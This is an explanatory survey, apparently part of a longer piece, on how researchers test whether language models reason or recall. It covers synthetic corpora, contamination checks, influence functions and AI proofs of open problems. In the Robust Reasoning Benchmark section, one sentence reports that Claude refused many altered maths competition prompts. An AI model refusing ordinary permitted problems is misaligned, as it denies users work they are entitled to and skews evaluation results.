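To check for copying, Eldan and Li measured how many runs of words the new stories shared with the training stories, and found little overlap. They also trained models to follow instructions without ever showing them two particular kinds of instruction together, and the models could still follow both at once. These tests cover new values and new combinations, since the openings and instructions differ from the training stories only in their details.

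A year later, Sherin Muckatira and colleagues made simple training text by filtering web text instead of having a model write it. They kept only text that fit a small vocabulary based on speech to children, then trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters. On tests limited to the same vocabulary, these models did about as well as models six times their size trained on unrestricted text. Muckatira and colleagues describe this as in-context learning emerging at a small scale. But the main gain was in zero-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a question but no worked examples, and a model can do these without learning anything new from the prompt. Their corpora also contained billions of tokens, so the result doesn't conflict with BabyLM, where training on 100 million words failed to produce robust learning from prompts.

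### Text with no meaning at all

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers, most with two layers, on algorithmically generated sequences that contained no facts, stories or English. In one set, every bracket had a properly nested partner, as in "([{}])". In others, the model had to repeat a string or remove repeated symbols from it. The researchers then trained each model further on a practical task and compared it with a model that started from random parameters.

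Every practical task improved with at least one kind of sequence, but the useful kind varied by task. Training on nested brackets helped a model find an item hidden in a long list, perhaps because matching a closing bracket requires remembering the opening one. Brackets that overlapped instead of nesting did not help. Sequences generated by algorithms prepared models for multiplication better than web text did.

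Shinnick and colleagues also tested which parts of the network produce the benefit. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in a text, and its feedforward layers process each position separately. A model that started with all the parameters of one trained to repeat strings scored 18.8% on finding the hidden item after further training. A model that started with only the attention layers copied and the rest random scored 99.0%. The attention layers had apparently learned a reusable way to look things up, while what the other layers had learned seems to have interfered with the new task.

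One exception was adding numbers written backwards, for which feedforward layers mattered more. Combining attention layers from one model with feedforward layers from another gave a starting point that scored at least 80% on all four tasks in the comparison, though several results varied widely between runs. To test whether pretraining merely gives the parameters a convenient size, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled them within each layer. This removed much of the benefit for finding items and for addition, but some remained for sorting.

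The experiment shows that a network can learn general operations, such as copying and matching, from text that contains no knowledge, and then use them to learn other tasks. The models trained on each practical task before the test, so they were not solving unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### A whole curriculum from 58,698 articles

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a much more ambitious synthetic corpus. A team led by the French company Pleias generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of the text is questions with reasoning steps and answers. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

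The team trained three models, each with 600 million parameters and the same computing budget, changing only the pretraining text. The two web-text models could not give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team trained them on about 140,000 extra conversations and exam questions.

| Pretraining text | Average on 22 multiple-choice tests | Average on 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
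| Educational PDF files from the web | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Synthetic corpus | 42.2% | 24.3% |

On the multiple-choice tests, the web-text models did little better than guessing. The models trained on the synthetic corpus probably did better partly because that corpus consists entirely of questions and answers, which gave them practice. The reasoning steps helped mainly on a few tests. When the team removed them from training, the score on a nuclear science test fell from 45% to 35%, but the multiple-choice average barely changed.

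The team measured factual precision by asking each model "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles, then checking each claim against Wikipedia. Of the claims that the article either supported or contradicted, the 600-million-parameter model got 79% right. Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size trained on over 200 times as many tokens, got 66%.

The most useful check used 600 subjects that were not among the seeds. The team's largest model declined to answer about 67% of these, compared with 20% of the seed subjects, and its precision fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with about the same number of active parameters declined to answer about only 7%, and its precision stayed at 81%. The titles of 302 of the subjects never appear in the training text, yet 55% of the synthetic model's checkable claims about them were right. Those were probably good guesses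 from the titles, which can indicate that a subject is a ship or a football club.

### The hidden teacher

This corpus can teach more than its seed articles contain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 81,000 examples, which the team used to train smaller models, mostly adapted from Google's Gemma. Those smaller models then generated the corpus. All of these models had been trained on far more text than the 58,698 seed articles. Suppose a seed article says that water slows neutrons in a reactor, and the generating model adds, to explain a step, that heavy water absorbs fewer of them. A later question about heavy water would look new relative to the article, but a model trained on the corpus could answer it by recall. The generating models also pass on ways of setting out a problem, which can raise a reasoning score without adding any facts.

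Such a corpus comes from a small set of sources but is not closed. The same problem affects dated models whose post-training relies on modern models. It also weakens BabyLM's word limit, which counts the words in a model's training data but not the words used to train any model that wrote that data. Bazin and colleagues note that the 2024 winner, which holds the best BLiMP scores above, drew a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a large model. BabyLM's 2026 rules also allow feedback from a teacher model in the main tracks.

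How much this matters depends on what each study claims, as the table shows from least to most affected:

| Training text | Writer | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-made sequences | A short program | None |
| *Britannica* and the standard BabyLM corpus | People | Very little |
| Filtered web text | Mostly people | Small, but the text may contain test questions |
| BabyLM entries with model-written text or feedback | People and large models | Moderate, since the word limit no longer bounds what reaches the model |
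| TinyStories | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Small for grammar, large for plot and consistency |
| Corpus from 58,698 articles | Models trained on Gemini's examples | Large for reasoning scores, smaller for factual precision |

TinyStories shows that a tiny network can write a coherent story. It doesn't show that simple language alone teaches a network how plots work, because GPT-4 created the plots in the training stories. GPT-4 also graded the network's stories and may have given higher scores to those that resembled its own.

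For the corpus built from Wikipedia, the factual test results are more reliable than the reasoning results, because the model's behaviour changed sharply outside the seed articles. The reasoning tests are public benchmarks, and nobody knows what Gemini or Gemma had learned about them. The team has published the corpus, so outsiders can search it for test questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3 that such searches miss text that teaches the same thing in other words.

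Vaira and colleagues trained some of their small models to imitate larger ones trained only on the same corpus, so the small models could not pick up outside knowledge. A model trained only on a sealed corpus could also write a synthetic one. TypewriterLM has already written questions for its own post-training, and a similar model could write simple stories. The stories would probably be clumsier than GPT-4's, but a reader could trace whatever a model learned from them to searchable text.

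## Testing large models whose training text is open-ended

The strongest language models are not trained on sealed corpora, so researchers change the test, estimate which documents an answer came from, or look at problems that the model was the first to solve.

### New versions of old tests

The most direct change is to write new questions of the same kind. GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from any language model. They matched this new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

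The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and some families, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size. The leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have a larger gap between the two scores (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that some of them had been trained on the test problems. Such a model can still solve new problems, as Phi-2 did when it scored 6% lower on GSM1k but solved more than half of it.

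Editing single questions allows a finer measurement. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would be false, so Ben is the knave and Ann the knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer flips, and a model that has memorized the first puzzle will tend to get the second wrong. The memorization score counts such failures:

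score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and only 40 of those after the change, scores 0.5.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. Memorization scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5. The same training also improved the models on unseen puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training, even when the models were trained on answers without reasoning steps. As Llama trained longer, it memorized more puzzles, but it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved when they were changed. A high memorization score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason.

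These results are for models from 2024, and others from that period look worse. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) recounts that scores for GPT-4 Turbo and similar models fell by more than 25% when questions were edited without changing the knowledge needed to answer them.

The strongest of the newer models hold up better. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) mechanically alters the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. It tested eight models. Most of the frontier models kept their accuracy, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Among models with downloadable weights, average accuracy fell by up to 54%. That loss is weak evidence of recall, because some of the failures came from the way the altered text splits into tokens. These models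 also got worse at later problems when they had to solve several in a row, which has nothing to do with whether they had seen the problems before.

*MemoReason* (2026) isolates the effect of memory better. It tests nine models on reasoning questions about a document, then about a version in which fictitious names replace the real ones. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did worse. On questions about time, five models' scores fell by 4.4% to 15.6%. When the answer stayed the same, only three models' scores fell by a statistically significant amount. Unfamiliar names alone apparently do little harm, so the models were probably relying partly on what they already knew about the real people and places.

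### Scores, rankings and a shortage of clean models

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers that 47 public models from about 2023 and 2024 gave to questions from four benchmarks and to paraphrases of those questions. They first tried the comparison on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder than the originals. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions showed no such advantage.

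Ranking the public models by their scores on paraphrased questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on the originals (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear contamination beyond that of other models. The largest case was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16.4 points.

This helps with choosing between models, but it doesn't settle whether any of them reason. If every model had memorized a fifth of a test, their ranking would be right and every score would be too high. Xiao and Cheng point out that their method can't detect contamination that all the models share. It also missed models trained on the paraphrases until the researchers added a third set of newly written questions.

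A simpler method, tried first, compared models older than a benchmark with models newer than it. But in one collection of 12 models, none was old enough for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. A dated-corpus model such as talkie fills that gap for nearly every modern benchmark, although its low scores make it a poor match for a strong model.

A more recent paper, *From Small to Large* (2026), found a larger effect within single models. It compared each of twelve models' accuracy on medical exam questions the model could reconstruct with its accuracy on the rest. The models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and the gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the choices. Some of this gap may come from the subject, since questions about common diseases are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When a larger model beat a smaller one from the same company,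 its extra correct answers tended to be on questions it was less able to reconstruct, so memorizing the exam probably doesn't explain why larger models do better.

### Tests newer than the model

Researchers can also wait for new text. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collect recently published news, fiction, scientific papers and code, and measure how well models predict it. Their compression rate is surprisingness on another scale:

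compression rate = 100 × bits per byte / 8

The sentence about the Moon, at 1.57 bits per byte, would have a rate of 19.6%. Gemma-4-31B, the best of 80 models, averaged 6.0% on text from July 2026. Its rate was 3.2% on C++ code, which is repetitive, and 9.2% on English fiction.

Models with lower rates also scored higher on the MMLU exam (rank correlation −0.88). This is mild evidence that the MMLU ranking doesn't come mostly from memorized questions, since such a ranking should have little to do with how well models predict new text. But larger models both predict better and memorize more, so size alone could produce much of the correlation.

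Tan and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the text is absent from training, since dates may be wrong and copies may have circulated earlier. Even with perfect dates, the test would be limited, because an article published in July 2026 consists mostly of much older facts and phrases.

The same limit affects a larger test using clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by Alibaba, on all 529,939 clues in a public collection covering 1984 to 2025. It answered 67.0% of them correctly, and 65.0% of the 8,950 that aired after its training text ended. The standard error of the second figure is about half a point, so the drop is probably real but small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 96% of 300 clues from the whole period and 95% of 300 that aired after Qwen's cutoff. This comparison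 is weaker because the paper gives no cutoff for Opus, a newer model whose training text may include the later clues.

Noever and McKee conclude that the models have transferable knowledge and aren't repeating clues. The Qwen result supports this. But a clue that aired in 2025 can ask about Polaris or the Library of Alexandria, and a model that answers it has recalled an old fact from a new description, which counts as a paraphrase on the ladder of test questions. Clues that use wordplay, such as anagrams, come closer to testing reasoning, and Qwen answered only 58% of those across the whole collection, against 88% of science clues. A separate score for wordplay clues after the cutoff would be more informative than the overall 65%.

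### Tracing an answer to its documents

Another approach leaves the question alone and looks for the training text behind the answer. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer became. Repeating that for millions of documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

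1. Compute how each parameter would have to change to make the answer more probable. This list of numbers is the answer's gradient.
2. Compute the same list for a training document, which gives the direction in which that document pushed the model.
3. Correct for how firmly the rest of the training text holds each parameter in place. A push on a parameter that many other documents also depend on has little lasting effect.
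4. Multiply the two lists, number by number, and add up the results. A large positive total means that the document probably made the answer more likely.

In symbols, with g for the two gradients and H for a matrix (the Hessian) that describes the firmness in step 3:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Document A has gradient (3, 0) and document B has (0, 2). Taking the dot product of each document's gradient with the answer's gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 2. If the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, correcting for curvature lowers A's score to 0.6, below B's 2. For a model with 35 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers use approximations that treat the layers as independent.

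Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million passages of pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

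| Among the 500 most influential passages | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appears | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions whose answer appears | Two questions | None |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found passages that contained a step of the solution, but these ranked low. High-ranking passages for slope questions often gave the method, as a formula or a few lines of code. Such passages were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger.

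A passage that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others, as a page explaining the formula should, while passages that influenced one factual answer were mostly irrelevant to the next. To check whether similar wording explained this, Ruis and colleagues added questions that looked like the reasoning ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation among them. They conclude that the models drew on procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to do something.

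The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that 2.5 billion tokens is a small sample, so the models might have relied on rare passages outside it that contain the answers. That seems unlikely for sums as common as 7 − 4, but they can't rule it out from the sample. The questions are also easy, and each task has one standard method, so the finding may not extend to problems where choosing the method is the hard part. They also did not examine the instruction training that followed pretraining. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) adapts influence functions to that later stage, where a model learns from another model's worked solutions.

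Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, were the first to check directly whether passages with high influence scores had the relevant content. Using a closed training set, they trained one small model on all the text and another after removing every sentence they could find with a given property. One property was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The model trained on all 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time, and the model trained without those sentences did so 54% of the time, close to guessing. The removed sentences had therefore taught the rule, so a good influence function should rank them highly.

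For four grammatical patterns, between 30% and 86% of the best method's ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property, and most of the others were related. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might rank highly. Facts were harder. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one.

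This weakens half of Ruis and colleagues' evidence. If influence functions often overlook sentences that state a fact, they may also overlook passages that contain the answer to a sum, so the absence of those answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence than it seems. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is harder to dismiss because Ruis and colleagues used influence functions for both. The methods and formulas that did appear among the top passages are also harder to dismiss. Sindlinger and colleagues' models are also far smaller than Cohere's, and earlier work suggests that influence functions pick out passages more abstractly related to the answer in larger models.

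In the same experiment, removing the sentences that paired the two halves of a fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-covered facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A model can apparently guess many facts from related text, or from which answers are common, so deleting the sentences that state a fact may not be enough to seal a corpus.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem nobody had solved. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, for example, concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges needed to walk between its two most distant corners. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so its limit is three, which is also its diameter.

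Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5% (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers, such as their product, always limits the diameter. The answer matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints, because its textbook form moves along the edges of a polytope. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its models, with a formal version that passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

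A second result followed in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers on "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. One such sphere is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted the proof for one, and the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

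A forgotten solution in an old journal is plausible for an obscure problem, but not for questions that specialists had worked on for years. A model could guess that the Hirsch statement is false, since experts were divided, but it couldn't guess a proof that Lean accepts. It also couldn't have found the example by trying small shapes. Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so only a general argument could establish its diameter. And nobody could have steered the model towards a known answer, as a judge could in the rediscovery tests with GPT-1900.

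The techniques, however, may have been in the training text. Santos's construction was public, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running Polymath3, an open online project on the problem, in 2010. The training text of a model trained on the web probably included those attempts and the reasons they failed. The model's proof may combine known tools in a new way, which is "new subject" on the ladder, or contain a new tool, which is "new procedure". Nobody can tell which applies without knowing what was in the training text.

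Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions or how much people steered the work. There is also no public count of failed attempts, so the proofs are weak evidence of how reliably the model reasons. Kalai notes that OpenAI also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture on the same day as the Hirsch disproof. The sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns that any large enough collection of sets must contain, was the subject of his other Polymath project. Even if people steered the model heavily, these proofs are much stronger evidence of reasoning beyond memorized answers than anything a small model has produced.

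### How the methods compare with sealed corpora

| Approach | Certainty about what was absent | Level of ability it can test | Cost | Can it identify the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or newer questions | Low: only the wording is new | Any, up to the strongest models | Low | Roughly, from the size of the drop |
| Influence functions | Low: researchers score only a sample | Easy mathematics and facts so far | High | Partly: they estimate which documents mattered |
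| Open problems | High for the answer, low for the techniques | Research | Undisclosed | No |
| Sealed corpora | Highest for generated worlds, lower for dated text, which can leak | Mostly elementary | Low for generated worlds, high for dated models | Best: researchers can change the text and retrain |

These studies require very different amounts of computation. Xiao and Cheng needed only published answers and a laptop. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining text for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so they ranked only a sample of the text. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for all their models and tests. Pretraining talkie would take roughly 14,000 hours on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

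The main weakness of sealed corpora is that the models trained on them have limited ability. No model trained on a dated corpus could attempt the Hirsch problem, and a transformer that chains invented facts does nothing mathematically impressive. But sealed corpora let an experimenter find out why a model succeeded. Venuto and Venuto could add one extra copy of each fact, retrain and see a failure disappear. The developer of a frontier model could in principle remove everything written about polytopes and retrain, but this would be prohibitively expensive, and related mathematics would remain in thousands of other documents.

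Researchers also use controlled training text to check whether methods that take less compute work. Xiao and Cheng could trust a negative result on public models only because their test had detected contamination in models with a known amount of it. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the relevant sentences themselves to learn how often influence functions fail. A natural next step is to trace TypewriterLM's answers to arithmetic problems through its published corpus, then delete the highest-ranked pages and retrain. If those pages taught the procedure, the model should get worse at problems it had never seen.

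## How size and text quality distort the comparison

A small model can fail a reasoning test because it has too few parameters or too little training text, because that text has many transcription errors, or because it had too little post-training to bring out what it had learned. None of these problems can explain a correct answer that isn't in the corpus, so a success of that kind is much stronger evidence about the model's reasoning than a failure.

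For a small model, passing a test can be much stronger evidence than failing it. To use invented numbers, suppose a small model has a 10% chance of passing if its kind can reason and a 0.1% chance if it can only recall. A pass multiplies the odds that this kind of model can reason by 100, while a fail multiplies them by 0.9 (90% divided by 99.9%). If a stronger model that can reason would pass 95% of the time, its failure cuts the odds to a twentieth of what they were. Leakage weakens the evidence from success. If later text in the corpus raises the recall-only chance to 5%, a pass by the small model only doubles the odds.

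### How much text each parameter gets

With a fixed amount of training compute, a builder who doubles the model's size must halve the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that error is lowest when both grow together, and many builders now aim for about 20 tokens per parameter. At that rate 13 billion parameters need 260 billion tokens, which is the amount talkie had.

| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
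|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 6.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 7.5 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

The guide gives the lowest error for a given training budget, not the minimum amount of text a model needs to be competent. Developers of small modern models train on far more text than it recommends because this improves a model that is still cheap to run. Llama 3 8B is about the size of TypewriterLM but was trained on nearly 280 times as much text. A comparison between models with the same number of parameters can therefore still be very unequal.

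### Reading the same text again

An earlier cutoff excludes more later knowledge, but it also leaves less text to train on, and nobody can write more text from 1913. The Harvard collection behind TypewriterLM holds 242 billion tokens. After applying the cutoff and cleaning the text, Luo and colleagues kept about 53 billion, counted with their own tokenizer. They trained the model on this corpus for 2.59 passes, a total of 140 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter.

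Whether that brings the model up to the guide depends on how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, with up to 16 passes. They compared each run with models of the same size that read everything only once, to find how much fresh text would have given the same error. For example, if a model reads 10 billion tokens four times and ends up as good as one that read 31 billion fresh tokens, its 30 billion repeated tokens were worth 21 billion fresh ones, or 0.7 each.

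A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value fell to a half after a number of passes that depended on the total tokens read per parameter:

passes until half value ≈ 2.7 × (tokens read per parameter)^0.24

For TypewriterLM's 19 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 passes, so its 2.59 were well within the useful range. Chai and Xiong also give a formula for the extra error compared with the same amount of fresh text:

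extra error ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = extra passes / distinct tokens per parameter

TypewriterLM's z is 1.59 / 7.5, or 0.21, and the extra error comes to about 0.004 bits per byte. The model averaged 1.24 on descriptions of events before its cutoff, so repetition seems to have raised its error very little. This is an extrapolation, since TypewriterLM is twenty times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula and was trained on scanned books instead of clean web pages. But it suggests that TypewriterLM trails talkie mainly for other reasons, including that talkie's pretraining used more than three times as much computation.

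Repeating a corpus helps a model only up to a point. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, error was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. With more passes, the models fitted the training text more closely but predicted new text worse. A fixed corpus therefore limits the useful size of a model as well as the number of passes. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results, the best model for a billion tokens had about 300 million parameters, or roughly three distinct tokens per parameter. If that ratio held at a larger scale, which nobody has tested, TypewriterLM's corpus could support a model about twice the size of TypewriterLM.

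The training method can ease these limits. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cut this overfitting by about 70%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Reading order matters too. When Chai and Xiong had models read each block of text several times in a row instead of once per pass, the error rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, over a hundred times the increase estimated for TypewriterLM.

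### What a model has room to store

The number of parameters also limits recall. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048 and carried 11 bits, so each sequence carried 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model could reduce its error only by storing the sequences. As the training set grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences.

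At that rate, talkie's 13 billion parameters could hold 46.8 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes. Its 260 billion training tokens come to about a terabyte of text, assuming four bytes per token. Even compressed to 1.2 bits per byte, the corpus would take about 156 gigabytes, so talkie could store about 4% of it.

Other estimates of capacity vary with the method. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that the model had seen a thousand times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 2 to 4 bits, and a test on very small models gave 0.785. Morris and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store information. But at any capacity in this range, talkie could not come close to storing its whole corpus verbatim.

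The calculation does not rule out a model storing part of its corpus. A library contains many editions of the Bible and of popular schoolbooks, and a model trains on those passages repeatedly unless someone removes the duplicates. Facts also take far less space than prose. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

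Templates also take up little capacity. If the pattern of a school word problem takes 1,000 bits, a million such patterns would fill only 2% of talkie's capacity. A model too small to memorize its books could still answer the farmer's problem with new numbers by filling in a stored pattern, so the capacity argument can't replace tests on a new subject or procedure.

Measured by capacity per distinct training token, a small historical model trained on little text can memorize a larger share of its training text than a modern model can. TypewriterLM has room for about 0.48 bits per distinct token, talkie for 0.18 and Llama 3 8B for 0.002.

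When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text, the models memorized passages until they reached their capacity, then relied more on patterns that also held for new text. With enough training data, they completed unseen passages about as often as passages from the training text. Those completions came from general patterns in the language, so reproducing a line from the corpus does not by itself prove recall.

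### The cost of bad transcription

One machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* rendered "the Emerald City" as "the Emerald Cit4". To measure how such errors affect training, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of texts from before 1931, using the same amount of computation, and averaged the results over 63 tests. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions had 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the machine transcriptions with simple rules for matching and replacing text raised this to about 70%.

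Levine and colleagues don't define learning efficiency precisely. If 70% means that the cleaned text is worth 70% as many tokens of human-transcribed text, talkie's 260 billion tokens are worth about 182 billion, or 14 per parameter. If a test score also rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation, losing the equivalent of 30% of the computation would lower the score by about 0.8 points. Losing 70%, as with the uncleaned text, would lower it by about 2.6. Under these assumptions, poor transcription would explain a small gap between talkie and its web-trained twin, but not a gap of ten points.

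An average over 63 tests may hide a larger effect on arithmetic. A reader can guess the missing letter in "Cit4" but can't restore a misread digit from its context. If the software misreads 2% of digits, about one in eight sums like "17 × 24 = 408", which has seven digits, would be false. To clean their text, Luo and colleagues discard fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, which removes a lot of garbled text but could also remove equations.

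Even if it were transcribed perfectly, old print would have a different mix of subjects from the web. Parliamentary debates, trial records and dialogues together make up only 0.4% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and the collection of dialogues contributes about one token in 80,000. The web has much more text in which people converse, ask for help or explain how to do something. The comparison between *Britannica* and the BabyLM corpus showed that such a difference can raise one skill and lower another even when the number of words is the same. Luo and colleagues did not test how the mix affected their model.

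### Knowledge that a model can't show

Weak post-training can hide some of a model's knowledge. On the test of historical events, talkie recalled about twelve times as many pre-cutoff events after post-training as before it. Some of the gain may come from knowledge it picked up in post-training, but most probably comes from a better grasp of what kind of answer is expected.

Post-training can help or hurt a model on the same benchmark. It hurt talkie when the model ranked given answers in *Chronologic*, but when models had to write their own answers, Underwood and colleagues found that post-training raised talkie's score on writing to a set context from 12.6 to 32.9. An experimenter who tested only one version in one format could misjudge what talkie had learned from the old books.

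Keeping post-training sealed may make a model's replies worse. Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM's replies to 376 everyday requests with those of GPT-1900, which has less than half as many parameters but learned from answers written by a modern model. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons after training on a small set of about 1,000 sealed examples, and 42.0% after training on a larger set. With 376 requests, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so only the second result is clearly below half. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was itself a modern model and may have preferred answers in a modern style, which TypewriterLM's builders were trying to avoid.

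### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A small model's failure would matter less if some abilities appeared only above a certain size, as Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022. On a set of arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply starting with the version that had 13 billion parameters and was trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. talkie has the same number of parameters and nearly the same number of training operations. If models trained on old text follow a similar curve, talkie is near the point where this kind of arithmetic begins, and models the size of GPT-1900 are well below it.

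Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that such jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a problem, as they do over the lines of a program, so smooth progress on each step can look like a sudden leap:

| Accuracy on each step | Five-step problem | Twenty-step problem |
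|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

When researchers gave partial credit, many of the sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models turned into gradual improvement. For models trained on sealed corpora, it is therefore useful to record how much probability the model gives to the correct answer as well as whether it answers correctly. A model that scores zero on twenty-step problems may be improving steadily on each step.

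Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number. The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the test problems in the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones learned both together. Only models above a still larger size grokked, learning the training problems first and the test problems after a delay.

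By Song and Ye's estimate, some of the smallest successful models had slightly too few parameters to memorize their training answers. With the prime 113, for instance, the training set holds about 43,000 bits of answers, which would take about 55,000 parameters to store. This is evidence against recall, because the rule takes less room than the list of answers. A larger model also does not always do better on reasoning tests. If training stops early, it may seem only to have memorized its answers, while a smaller model trained for the same time has already found the rule.

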